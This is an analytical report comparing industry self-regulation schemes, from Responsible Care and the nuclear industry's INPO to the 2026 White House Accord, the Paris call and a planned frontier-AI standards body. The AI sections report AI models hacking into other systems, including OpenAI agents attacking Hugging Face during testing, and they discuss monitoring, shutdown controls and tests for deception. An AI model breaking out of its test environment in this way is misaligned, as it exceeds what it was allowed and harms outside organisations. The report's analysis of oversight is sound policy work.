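Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied the frequency and severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. They found no statistically significant effect either. Accidents are rare, though, so even a useful reduction could be hard to detect.

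These findings are consistent with the better results for ISO 14001, because the ISO studies compared certified facilities with uncertified ones, while these two studies measured what certification added to a programme that companies had already joined. But the findings make it hard to believe that auditors alone would have fixed Responsible Care, especially if the auditors checked how companies managed pollution rather than how much they emitted.

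The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities now undergo third-party audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent since 2017. It gives no figure for non-members, which may have cut theirs by just as much.

### The institute that followed Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission called for strict government standards and said the industry must also set and police its own. That December, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

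INPO's board consists mainly of the chief executives of the companies it inspects, which could make it lenient. The industry helps develop the standards, but INPO has the final say, according to slides published by CSIS, an American think tank.

#### Two weeks inside the plant

According to *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, INPO then inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest were staff from other companies who came for that one inspection.

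The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data and another two weeks on site, where it watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at maintenance, training and how managers responded to mistakes. Writing and reviewing the report took up to two more weeks. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want plants to do only what was on them.

Every plant then received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 percent got a 1, and 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or 4. Once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives in a private room and revealed every site's grade. A chief executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes the session as a ranking from best to worst.

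The public doesn't see the grades. INPO shares lessons with other plants but removes the name of the plant they came from. This secrecy may make staff more candid with inspectors, but it also means customers and neighbours can't put pressure on a badly run plant.

#### The insurer and the regulator

INPO can't fine a company or close a plant, but organisations with more power see its findings. One was Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which might have to pay for an accident. In 1984, Philadelphia Electric agreed to have INPO send the insurer every evaluation of the company's reactors, which the insurer had asked for as a condition of insurance.

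The other is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, which can order a plant to shut down. The oil spill commission reported that INPO met the NRC four times a year and notified it of serious problems at particular plants. By the time King and Lenox wrote, the NRC had twice been shown one of INPO's assessments. In one of those cases, the NRC inspected the plant itself and ordered a shutdown.

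INPO also runs one part of the regulator's system, the required accreditation of training programmes at nuclear plants, under the NRC's yearly oversight. Five-member panels make the decisions, and three members of each must come from outside the nuclear utilities, according to *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an interview with an INPO executive.

#### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

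This system usually works in private, but one case is documented at length. In January 1988 the president of Philadelphia Electric forwarded to the NRC a confidential letter about Peach Bottom, the company's nuclear plant in Pennsylvania (Austin, 1988). INPO's president, Zack Pate, had written the letter to a member of the company's board.

INPO had found declining performance at the plant in December 1984. It held its next evaluation earlier than normal, in December 1985, and gave the plant the lowest grade. It told the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". In late 1986 it raised the grade slightly, to a 4. The NRC also had complaints, and its chairman met privately with the chief executive that November.

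On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. Neither organisation had discovered this in an inspection. Philadelphia Electric had hired six engineers from General Electric to make the operators more professional, and they went to the NRC after failing to get the company's managers to act. One person interviewed by the company described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep. Others described video games and rubber-band fights.

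The company replaced the plant manager and disciplined the operators, but apparently nobody at headquarters. INPO inspected again in September 1987 and gave the plant another 5. When Pate asked to see the company's internal investigation, the company resisted at first, then let an INPO manager read the material at its offices.

In his letter of 11 January 1988, Pate bypassed the company's executives and supplied copies for every director. He called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed a defensive culture set by the company's top managers. He wrote that moving the same people into new posts wouldn't fix it. He also asked the company to send the letter to its insurer, the NRC and the other owners of Peach Bottom.

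Austin told the NRC that the letter raised no new substantive issues. He resigned five days later, on 3 February, according to the campaign group TMIA (2019). In March Philadelphia Electric Company (1988) announced a new president and a new head of nuclear operations. It also said that its chief executive, James Everett, would retire the following month, though he kept a seat on the board.

INPO's pressure very likely helped to force these changes. The executives kept their positions for ten months after the shutdown, then lost them within weeks of a letter in which INPO demanded that someone at headquarters be held accountable. But the regulator had already closed the plant, which gave the board a strong reason to listen. INPO had been warning the company since 1984, with little success before the closure.

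The case also raises doubts about how automatic INPO's penalties are. The oil spill commission wrote that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom ran for more than a year after first receiving that grade, until the NRC stepped in.

#### An industry with no outsiders

Rees gave the first in-depth account of INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and judged its self-regulation a surprising success. The oil spill commission also described INPO as a useful model. Neither could compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did, because INPO covered every commercial nuclear plant in the United States.

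Comparing plants before and after 1979 doesn't solve the problem, because companies gained experience over those years and the government changed its oversight. Jeff Place, the INPO executive whom Gallier interviewed, gave the companies most of the credit for the industry's improvement and named several other organisations alongside INPO. Researchers could instead check whether plants improve faster after a bad grade, but they would need the grades, which are secret. Even then, a plant that had an unusually bad year would probably improve somewhat without any help.

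INPO keeps detailed measurements. Place said that just under 70 percent of its plants were in the category needing the least attention, and that INPO wanted 90 percent there by 2030. INPO also aims to halve, over ten years, the number of events that could lead to more serious ones, and he said the industry had beaten its target every year. These figures are encouraging, but INPO defines the categories itself.

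Place said INPO had had little contact with some developers of new reactors, particularly very small ones. If some of these developers operate reactors without joining, researchers could eventually compare them with INPO's members, although the new reactors would differ from the old ones in many other ways.

### Why a programme without penalties attracts poor performers

Economists call the problem *adverse selection*. In an invented example, belonging to a safety programme is worth $2 million a year to a dirty company because it protects the company's reputation. Membership is worth only $500,000 to a clean company, which already has a good name. The paperwork to join costs $300,000.

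If nobody checks, the dirty company gains $1.7 million by joining and the clean one gains $200,000. Both join, but the dirty company has more reason to. If auditors instead expel any member that lacks equipment costing $3 million a year, the dirty company would lose $1.3 million by joining, so it stays out. The clean company already has the equipment and still joins, so membership gives outsiders some evidence that a company is clean.

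Membership can also help a company defend itself after an accident, because it can point to the industry's code and argue that it followed accepted practice. This defense is most useful to companies that think they are likely to have an accident.

King and Lenox's finding that dirtier companies joined fits this account. But they found no sign that the problem grew over time, with more polluters joining and cleaner companies leaving to protect their reputations. The companies that joined or left after 1990 looked much like the existing members.

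#### When companies share one reputation

The title of Rees's book refers to a different incentive. After Three Mile Island, an accident at one company's plant could turn the public against all the others, so each had a reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country. Gallier quotes Place as saying that accidents by newcomers would likewise create difficulties for the entire industry.

Chemical companies shared a reputation too, as the polls after Bhopal showed. One difference is that many more companies shared it. If a scandal costs an industry $1.5 billion and the loss falls evenly, each of 26 nuclear companies loses about $58 million, while each of 1,500 chemical companies loses $1 million. A nuclear company can therefore justify spending far more on policing its peers. In practice the loss isn't even, so a giant such as DuPont may have enough at stake to work on the industry's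 reputation whatever smaller companies do.

Another weakness, according to King and Lenox, is that a trade association can help its members by improving the industry's image without reducing pollution. They call the industry's shared good name a "reputational commons". Fishermen who overfish run out of fish, but a chemical company suffers from pollution mainly when the public blames the industry for it.

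King and Lenox also drew on Rees's work to explain why INPO had done better. Nuclear companies were few, and government regulation limited competition between them. The companies also answered to the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need penalties from well-informed outsiders, such as a regulator, an independent certifier or the press. The later certification studies suggest that involving an outsider isn't always enough.

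The oil spill commission judged Responsible Care more favourably. It noted that the association could expel members, but credited the programme's success mostly to leading executives who pressed others to comply. This pressure may well have worked on particular companies, but the emissions records show little evidence that it improved the membership as a whole.

INPO would also be hard to copy. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* notes that offshore drilling involves many more kinds of company and technology than nuclear power does, that joint action could break antitrust law, and that operators have trade secrets to protect. Staff at the NRC, the nuclear regulator, have proposed reducing the number of baseline inspection procedures from 47 to 30, and in July 2025 the agency began inspecting only the minimum sample for each procedure. INPO's inspections will matter more if the NRC does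 fewer, but companies may also take INPO's warnings less seriously if they think the NRC is less likely to act on them.

### Do treaties constrain countries or screen them?

Political scientists have had a similar argument about treaties, which are also usually voluntary. By the 1990s, many scholars had noticed that countries mostly kept to the treaties they signed, often without any threat of punishment, and some concluded that enforcement didn't matter much.

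George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom disagreed in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), arguing that countries often comply because a treaty requires little more than they would have done anyway. If ten countries already plan to cut a pollutant by 5 percent and sign a treaty requiring that cut, they will all comply without changing their plans. A treaty requiring a 30 percent cut would make cheating more tempting, so it would need stronger enforcement.

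Responsible Care's pollution code was undemanding in this sense, since it named no amount. Almost any company could truthfully report that it was complying.

The next dispute was about Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. Members that accept its obligations promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as buying imports, without the Fund's approval. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries that had made this promise were less likely to impose such restrictions.

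Jana von Stein challenged this in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005). Countries may make the promise when they already expect to be able to keep it, perhaps because their governments are committed to open trade in ways that no dataset records. The treaty would then screen countries, separating those likely to comply from the rest, without constraining them. Von Stein used a statistical model to correct for such hidden differences, as Potoski and Prakash did for ISO 14001, and found that the promise itself had little effect.

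Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They accepted that selection was a problem but argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A cautious government might sign only when it expects to comply, but having signed could then make it harder to change course in a crisis. They also objected that von Stein's correction relied on strong assumptions about the hidden differences. When they compared signatories with similar countries that hadn't signed, signing still made a considerable difference. However, that comparison can account only for recorded differences, so a government's private intentions could still distort the result.

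## The White House Accord and the Paris call of 2026: two pledges with different signatories

Six American AI companies signed the White House Accord, a safety pledge, on 29 September 2026, and ten AI companies from seven countries signed another, the Paris call, on 9 November. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both. Neither pledge carries a penalty, so von Stein's doubt about treaties applies here too. The companies may have signed because they already expected to comply.

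### What the Accord's signatories promised

The Accord is one page of text and a page of signatures. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed it, along with Elon Musk for xAI, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and President Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the wording. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

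1. **Internal controls** monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to ensure that models don't hack into other systems.
2. **An internal team** checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator** independently assesses whether the controls work.
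4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

Suppose a developer has software that raises an alarm when a model under test tries to reach the internet. The internal team would check that the alarm works, and the auditor would check it again. If the alarm failed, the committee would make sure somebody repaired it. But none of them would have to decide whether the model is too dangerous to release, because the Accord sets no limit on acceptable risk.

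The promise about hacking followed the incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. It is the most concrete part of the first layer, since a break-in is easier to recognise than a control that isn't "robust". But a company whose model broke into a hospital's computers could still reply that its controls were robust and the model got around them.

The National Law Review points out that the Accord imposes no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. The Accord also doesn't specify who counts as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test, or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. The board committee's powers are also vague. The committee must ensure that the company fixes problems, but the Accord doesn't require the company to fix them before a release.

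Trump called the standards "morally binding" and said the companies understood they had to police themselves, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who coordinate the government's AI policy. The group has no stated power to enforce the Accord, but its members followed up with the companies in December.

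### The December deadlines

On 3 December, officials from the task force met representatives of the six signatories and set dates for several parts of the Accord. The White House statement quoted by CNA names SpaceX, xAI's owner, instead of xAI.

| Step | Deadline | How firm the wording is | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team | 31 December 2026 | "Agreed to" | Nothing, unless the company describes the team |
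| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | "Agreed to" | Nothing, unless the company or auditor confirms it |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | "Agreed to" | Whether there is an announcement |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | "Committed to" | Nothing, unless the company publishes them |
| Hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | "Will aim to" | Nothing, unless the company reports the meeting |

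In October, a company without an auditor could say that it was still looking for one. Without a deadline, it could have kept saying so for years, but giving that answer on 1 January 2027 would mean admitting that it had missed the deadline. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), still called the Accord nonbinding but wrote that the meeting "adds heft" to it.

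The wording about the board committee is the weakest, but it weakens only the deadline. The September text commits each company to designating a committee, without the qualifier "aim to". A company that never designated one would therefore break the original promise, although it could keep saying it planned to designate one later.

A deadline also doesn't improve what a company delivers. A company could meet the deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract with a friendly consultancy on 31 December, since there is no date for finishing the first audit. If its board committee met a month later, the auditor might have little to report. The company's minimum standards, which it would have written itself, might be new that same day.

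The announcement is the easiest step to check because it is the only one that is public by nature. Journalists will have to ask about the others, as the Brennan Center did with the 2023 commitments. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the task force has 120 days from its creation to produce a report on AI's risks and opportunities. The report is therefore due about 1 February 2027, the day after the last of the Accord's deadlines. Officials could use the report to name the companies that met the deadlines, though nothing seems to require this.

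### What the Paris call adds

French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 government leaders, company executives, researchers and campaigners on 9 November, some of them by video. The meeting ended with the signing of the Paris call. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives a detailed account of the French presidency's statement. Developers of advanced models promised to:

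- tell the public about their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks;
- help qualified independent experts evaluate the models;
- set up ways to interrupt a model's operation;
- strengthen their own internal oversight.

The signatories also agreed to improve early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents, including cyberattacks and possible losses of control. They plan to develop a common framework for evaluating models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in a shared public repository. Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

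The Accord's auditor checks whether a company's controls work as the company intended, while the Paris call's outside experts evaluate the model itself, with special attention to cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. If a company had no control to stop its model from helping with a chemical weapon, an auditor who tested only the existing controls could miss the danger, but an expert who asked the model for help might find it quickly.

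The shutdown promise requires a company to be able to interrupt its model, but the company still decides when things have gone badly enough to do so. BetaKit describes the companies as committed to shutting their systems down when things go wrong, without defining what would count. The promise is also easier to keep when a company runs a model on its own servers, as OpenAI can, than when people download and run their own copies, which Mistral can't switch off.

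Early warning is even less settled, because the signatories will only study whether to create a dedicated international mechanism for it. Until they decide who must be warned and how quickly, it will be hard to show that a company warned the wrong people or warned them too late. Libnanews (2026) reports that the French presidency's statement included no timetable or system of sanctions. The public repository would let outsiders see which companies' results were missing, but nobody has built it yet.

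Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that the call would never work without regulators to follow up, because voluntary promises hadn't worked before (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). He had no objection to its content.

#### Seven companies or ten?

Reports of the Paris call disagree about how many companies signed. Canada's government named ten, and both Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) and Trend's *Bir neçə ölkə və texnologiya şirkətləri süni intellekt təhlükəsizliyi ilə bağlı bəyannamə* list them. The other figure, seven, seems to be the number of companies whose executives attended the meeting, which is how ABC Color uses it. The remaining three presumably signed without attending.

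Sources also disagree about which governments signed. The Canadian list has Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Global News adds Japan, whose prime minister attended but said that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. Britain's prime minister and the American treasury secretary also took part, but neither country is on the Canadian list. Four civil society groups signed as well, including SaferAI, the organisation for which Stelling and colleagues scored safety frameworks. Others can still sign.

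### Who signed which pledge

The last column of the table shows whether each company was on METR's December 2025 list of developers with a published safety framework. The table includes Amazon because it is a large American developer that signed neither pledge.

| Company | Home country | White House Accord | Paris call | Published framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
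| OpenAI | United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | United States | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | United States | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | United States | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | United States | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | United States | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hugging Face | United States | No | Yes | No |
| Cohere | Canada | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral AI | France | No | Yes | No |
| Black Forest Labs | Germany | No | Yes | No |
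| Domyn | Italy | No | Yes | No |
| Sakana AI | Japan | No | Yes | No |
| Synthesia | United Kingdom | No | Yes | No |
| Amazon | United States | No | No | Yes |

#### Safety practice

All six signatories of the Accord had published a framework, but only four of the ten Paris signatories had. The difference probably has more to do with their products than with how careful they are. Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters, so it has less reason than OpenAI to publish thresholds for biological weapons.

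The scores on the 2023 White House commitments allow a slightly better comparison, although they date from 2024. Among companies with a score, the five Accord signatories averaged 71 percent and the four Paris signatories averaged 70 percent. Anthropic and OpenAI are in both groups and raise both averages. Without them, the three remaining Accord signatories average 64 percent and the two remaining Paris signatories average 58 percent, but these groups are far too small to learn anything from.

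Each pledge also has signatories that scored poorly on safety. The Paris signatories include Anthropic, which had the highest score in SaferAI's study of frameworks, and Cohere, which had the lowest. xAI signed the Accord and finished in the bottom five of the July 2026 Safety Index. Signing either pledge is therefore poor evidence that a company was already careful.

#### Location and invitations

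Location explains much more about who signed. The Accord came out of a White House meeting with American companies, and CBS News lists the same six companies as attending and signing. Microsoft and Amazon are also American and did not sign, but they may not have been at the meeting. Mark Zuckerberg wrote afterwards that the leaders of "every major American lab" had committed to the controls, which overlooks both companies.

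The list of Paris signatories also resembles the guest list for a lunch on AI that Macron hosted in June at a summit of the G7, a group of seven large democracies. KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026) names ten AI companies that were represented there. Eight of them signed the Paris call five months later, but Google DeepMind and Meta did not.

Location can't explain the absence of Google and Meta. Google had signed the EU code, so it wasn't avoiding European safety texts in general. Meta had refused to sign the code, so its absence is less surprising. Neither company appears to have given a public reason, and they may not have been asked to sign.

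#### Politics

A week before the Accord, Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Karadeglija's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). That same day, 20 countries called for stronger oversight and suggested exploring an international institution that could set standards and help verify compliance. Canada, Finland and Norway signed that statement and later the Paris call. A company that wanted to please the US government might therefore have chosen not to sign the Paris call.

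OpenAI and Anthropic signed both pledges, and Microsoft signed only the French one, so signing the French pledge can't have seemed very politically risky. Washington had also sent its treasury secretary to the meeting. OpenAI's signature fits its earlier position, since Sam Altman had called at the June lunch for an international forum with agreed testing standards.

Cohere had its own political reasons to prefer the Paris call. Two weeks before the Accord, its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, objected to "a few companies in Silicon Valley setting the bar" for everyone else, as CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) reported. The Canadian government, which signed the Paris call, had also just announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, which gave the company a fairly good reason to sign alongside the prime minister.

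Invitations and national ties explain most of the difference in who signed each pledge, and safety practice explains very little. Researchers who later find that the Accord's signatories have better controls than other companies may therefore mostly be comparing large American developers with everyone else.

### Did the Accord ask for anything new?

A sceptic could argue that the Accord's signatories promised only what they already did. All six had published safety frameworks, and California already required its largest developers to describe their internal governance and use of outside assessors. Before it signed, Anthropic had planned to hire an outside reviewer about once a year. The National Law Review calls the arrangement familiar from other industries, where companies routinely combine internal checks, outside audits and board oversight.

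That argument is fairly convincing for Anthropic but not for all six signatories. All six were in Stelling and colleagues' study, where only five companies scored above zero for internal audit, so at least one signatory's framework promised no internal audit. If Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI already had adequate controls, their models' break-ins are also hard to explain.

On a more favourable reading, public promises give regulators and courts something to hold the companies to. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that breaks its promises, presumably under the law on deceptive claims. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Commission, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so he will probably keep the promises in mind. If a model caused serious harm and its developer had skipped the promised audit, the victims could also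 cite the Accord in court as evidence of negligence.

The companies wrote in the Accord that they were committed to these controls "regardless of whether this is required", which supports this reading. A company that dropped its auditor would find it awkward to argue that no law had made it hire one. The companies also wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and Cato notes that some proposals in Congress take a similar approach.

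Cato has doubts too, because a new developer that never signed would owe nothing under the Accord unless a court decided that the Accord's controls had become standard industry practice, which could take years. Cato also worries that the government could punish companies too freely, because the Accord doesn't limit which tools officials may use. In June, the government showed how powerful those tools were when it barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models and Anthropic took the models offline. That dispute had nothing to do with the Accord, but a company thinking of leaving would probably remember it, so leaving could have worse consequences than the text suggests.

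The favourable reading became more convincing in December. A regulator would struggle to prove that a company's controls weren't "robust", but could check the date on its contract with an auditor. The Accord therefore gives others a stronger claim against a signatory that doesn't hire an auditor than against one that hires a bad auditor.

It is too early to tell whether either pledge changed what companies do, but a small test of the Accord will be possible in January 2027. Microsoft and Amazon, two large American developers with published frameworks, did not sign it. If Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI all have external auditors by then and Microsoft and Amazon don't, that would be some evidence that signing had an effect. An audit of Anthropic would be weak evidence, since it had already planned an outside review. The comparison will also get harder with time, because Illinois will require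 annual audits from 2028 and companies may start preparing early whether or not they signed.

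## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The White House Accord requires six companies to hire external auditors but doesn't specify who is qualified to audit them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the six, are planning a private body that could decide this for the whole industry, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would give developers a common standard to adopt or reject, but in early December 2026 it was still only a plan.

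### From a federal watchdog to a private body

The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. On 14 July 2026 he called for an American watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate a slowdown if the dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed that it work as follows:

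1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold. Any model that reaches the threshold counts as a frontier model, whether it is open or closed and whatever country it comes from.
2. Developers voluntarily hand over their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release.
3. The body, working with federal agencies and national laboratories, tests the models for dangerous skills such as hacking, and for signs of deception.
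4. Once the tests prove reliable, a frontier model must pass them before its developer can release it in the United States.

The industry would provide most of the authority's funding. Developers would help write the first tests, but the authority would later build its own secret tests so that no company could train a model to pass them. One weakness is that developers would hand over their models "up to 30 days" before release, which sets a maximum but no minimum. A developer could comply by handing over its model the day before release, leaving reviewers almost no time to find problems.

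Within a day, the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had endorsed the plan to varying degrees, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed with its direction but wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei, Hassabis and Sam Altman of OpenAI all favoured a body that could certify compliance and limit access to models it judged too dangerous.

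The federal part of the plan then stalled when a draft White House executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The three companies had started discussing a joint body before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later. On 24 September, The Information reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

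None of the three companies appears to have announced the Authority's launch by early December. No company statement seems to support an online claim that they founded it in early October. The Accord's signatories must hire their auditors by 31 December, so they will probably choose them before the Authority has approved any auditors.

### What the Authority would do

According to press reports that Stan summarised, the Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Each of these functions could replace a vague promise with a rule that outsiders can check.

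For example, the Accord's signatories promised controls to keep their models from hacking into other systems. A testing standard could require a developer to run each new model on 1,000 set tasks in an environment with a decoy route to the internet, and to report every time the model tried to use that route. A developer that skipped the test or left out an attempt would clearly have broken the standard.

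A common rule on incidents could close the gap in California's SB 53 by requiring a report whenever a model breaks into another organisation's computers, even if nobody is hurt. Certifying auditors would make it harder for a developer to hire a friendly consultancy, if the Authority were willing to reject some auditors.

The founders haven't publicly settled whether the Authority would test models itself, as Hassabis wanted, or only write the tests. Writing tests without running them would cost less, but the Authority would then learn only what developers or their auditors told it.

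It is also unclear which companies would join the Authority. Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the Accord but may not join. Two weeks before Nvidia signed, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called warnings that AI could destroy humanity "irresponsible", according to The Straits Times. Nor is it clear whether the Authority would cover models that anyone can download, as Hassabis's proposal did. There is a good reason to include them, since testing before release matters most when a company can't take back the copies people have downloaded.

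### The financial regulator it would copy

The three companies are basing the planned authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private non-profit that regulates American brokerage firms, which buy and sell shares and other securities for customers. The firms fund it, but it is much more powerful than an ordinary trade association.

Federal law requires nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join FINRA, which writes rules for its members, examines their records and can fine, suspend or expel them. In 2021 it ordered Robinhood, a share-trading app, to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation over failures that included misleading customers. A firm that FINRA expels generally loses the right to deal with the public.

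The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. It approves most of FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished. Expulsion is FINRA's most powerful sanction, but in 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm called Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought a private body probably couldn't put a company out of business without the government's review.

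| | FINRA | Hassabis's July proposal | The Authority, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies take part? | Nearly all brokers that deal with the public | Not at first, but later for release in the US | Not settled |
| Who examines them? | FINRA | The new body, with government laboratories | Certified auditors, and possibly the Authority |
| What follows a breach? | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Eventually, no US release for a model that fails | Not settled |
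| What does leaving cost? | The right to deal with the public | Eventually, access to the US market | Unknown |
| Which public agency supervises? | The SEC | Federal oversight | None |

Without legal backing, the Authority couldn't stop an expelled developer from releasing its next model. The developer would lose whatever reputation came with membership, and Hassabis hopes that this will matter. He told Axios that undergoing the tests would be a "prestige kind of asset" because it would signal that a company was at the frontier, TechCentral reported. That gives newcomers a much stronger reason to join than it gives OpenAI or Google, since everyone already knows those two are at the frontier.

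Contracts could fill part of the gap. Members could agree to pay a fixed sum for each breach, and the Authority could sue any that refused to pay. Corporate customers or insurers could also insist on the Authority's certificate. Members could still resign before a breach to avoid paying, but the contract could require a year's notice. A developer that wanted to release a model without testing would then have to announce its departure long before the launch, which would give its customers time to ask why.

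### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have also made promises that don't depend on the Authority. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI.

An outsider working inside a company could see dangers that a review before release would miss. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. A reviewer who received the finished model 30 days before launch might have been too late to prevent the attack, but one already inside OpenAI could have asked why the test environment had a route to the internet.

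The two promises match, but the companies have no joint contract. If Anthropic removed its embedded evaluators, OpenAI would have no right to demand their return and might be tempted to do the same. Both companies could also say they had embedded evaluators even if one let them watch training and publish what they found, while the other showed them only finished test results and required them to keep quiet.

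Banking has a stronger version of this arrangement. The examiners whom American regulators station at the largest banks work for the government and have a legal right to see the banks' records. Embedded evaluators would have only the rights that the developer gave them. The Authority could strengthen those rights with a standard contract, which might guarantee access to certain records and forbid a developer from dismissing an evaluator over an unwelcome finding.

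### A common limit on capability

The Seoul commitments let each company choose its own limit on dangerous models. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers accept the same limits, based partly on a measure called *perplexity*. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their methods for understanding and monitoring AI had reached a specified milestone.

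#### What perplexity measures

A language model predicts text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity is low when the model gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. OpenAI reports its logarithm, which for a text of N tokens is:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / N, with n = N

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token in the text, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. If a text has two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the log-perplexity is −(ln 0.8 + ln 0.2) / 2 ≈ 0.92. The perplexity is e^0.92, or about 2.5, so the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice between 2.5 equally likely tokens.

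OpenAI tested its models on parts of its internal code that it had kept out of their training, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). The table pairs the figures with the abilities OpenAI linked to them, as described in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The perplexity column assumes that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

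| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that OpenAI linked to this level |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further abilities that OpenAI expects but can't predict |

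Small changes in the score have accompanied large changes in what the models can do. Pachocki acknowledged that nobody could have easily predicted which abilities would appear at which score. This is a reason to stop at an agreed score instead of waiting for a dangerous ability to appear in a test, because developers may not be testing for the right one. But it also makes the score hard to choose, since nobody knows whether the next serious danger will appear at 0.70 or 0.60.

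He considers this urgent because AI could help researchers find many improvements in *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of building a model, as soon as 2027. He expects progress in monitoring to be too slow to keep up. Developers now monitor many models by reading the reasoning the models write before answering. He gave a successor to this method as an example of the milestone that developers should reach first.

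#### How outsiders could check a breach

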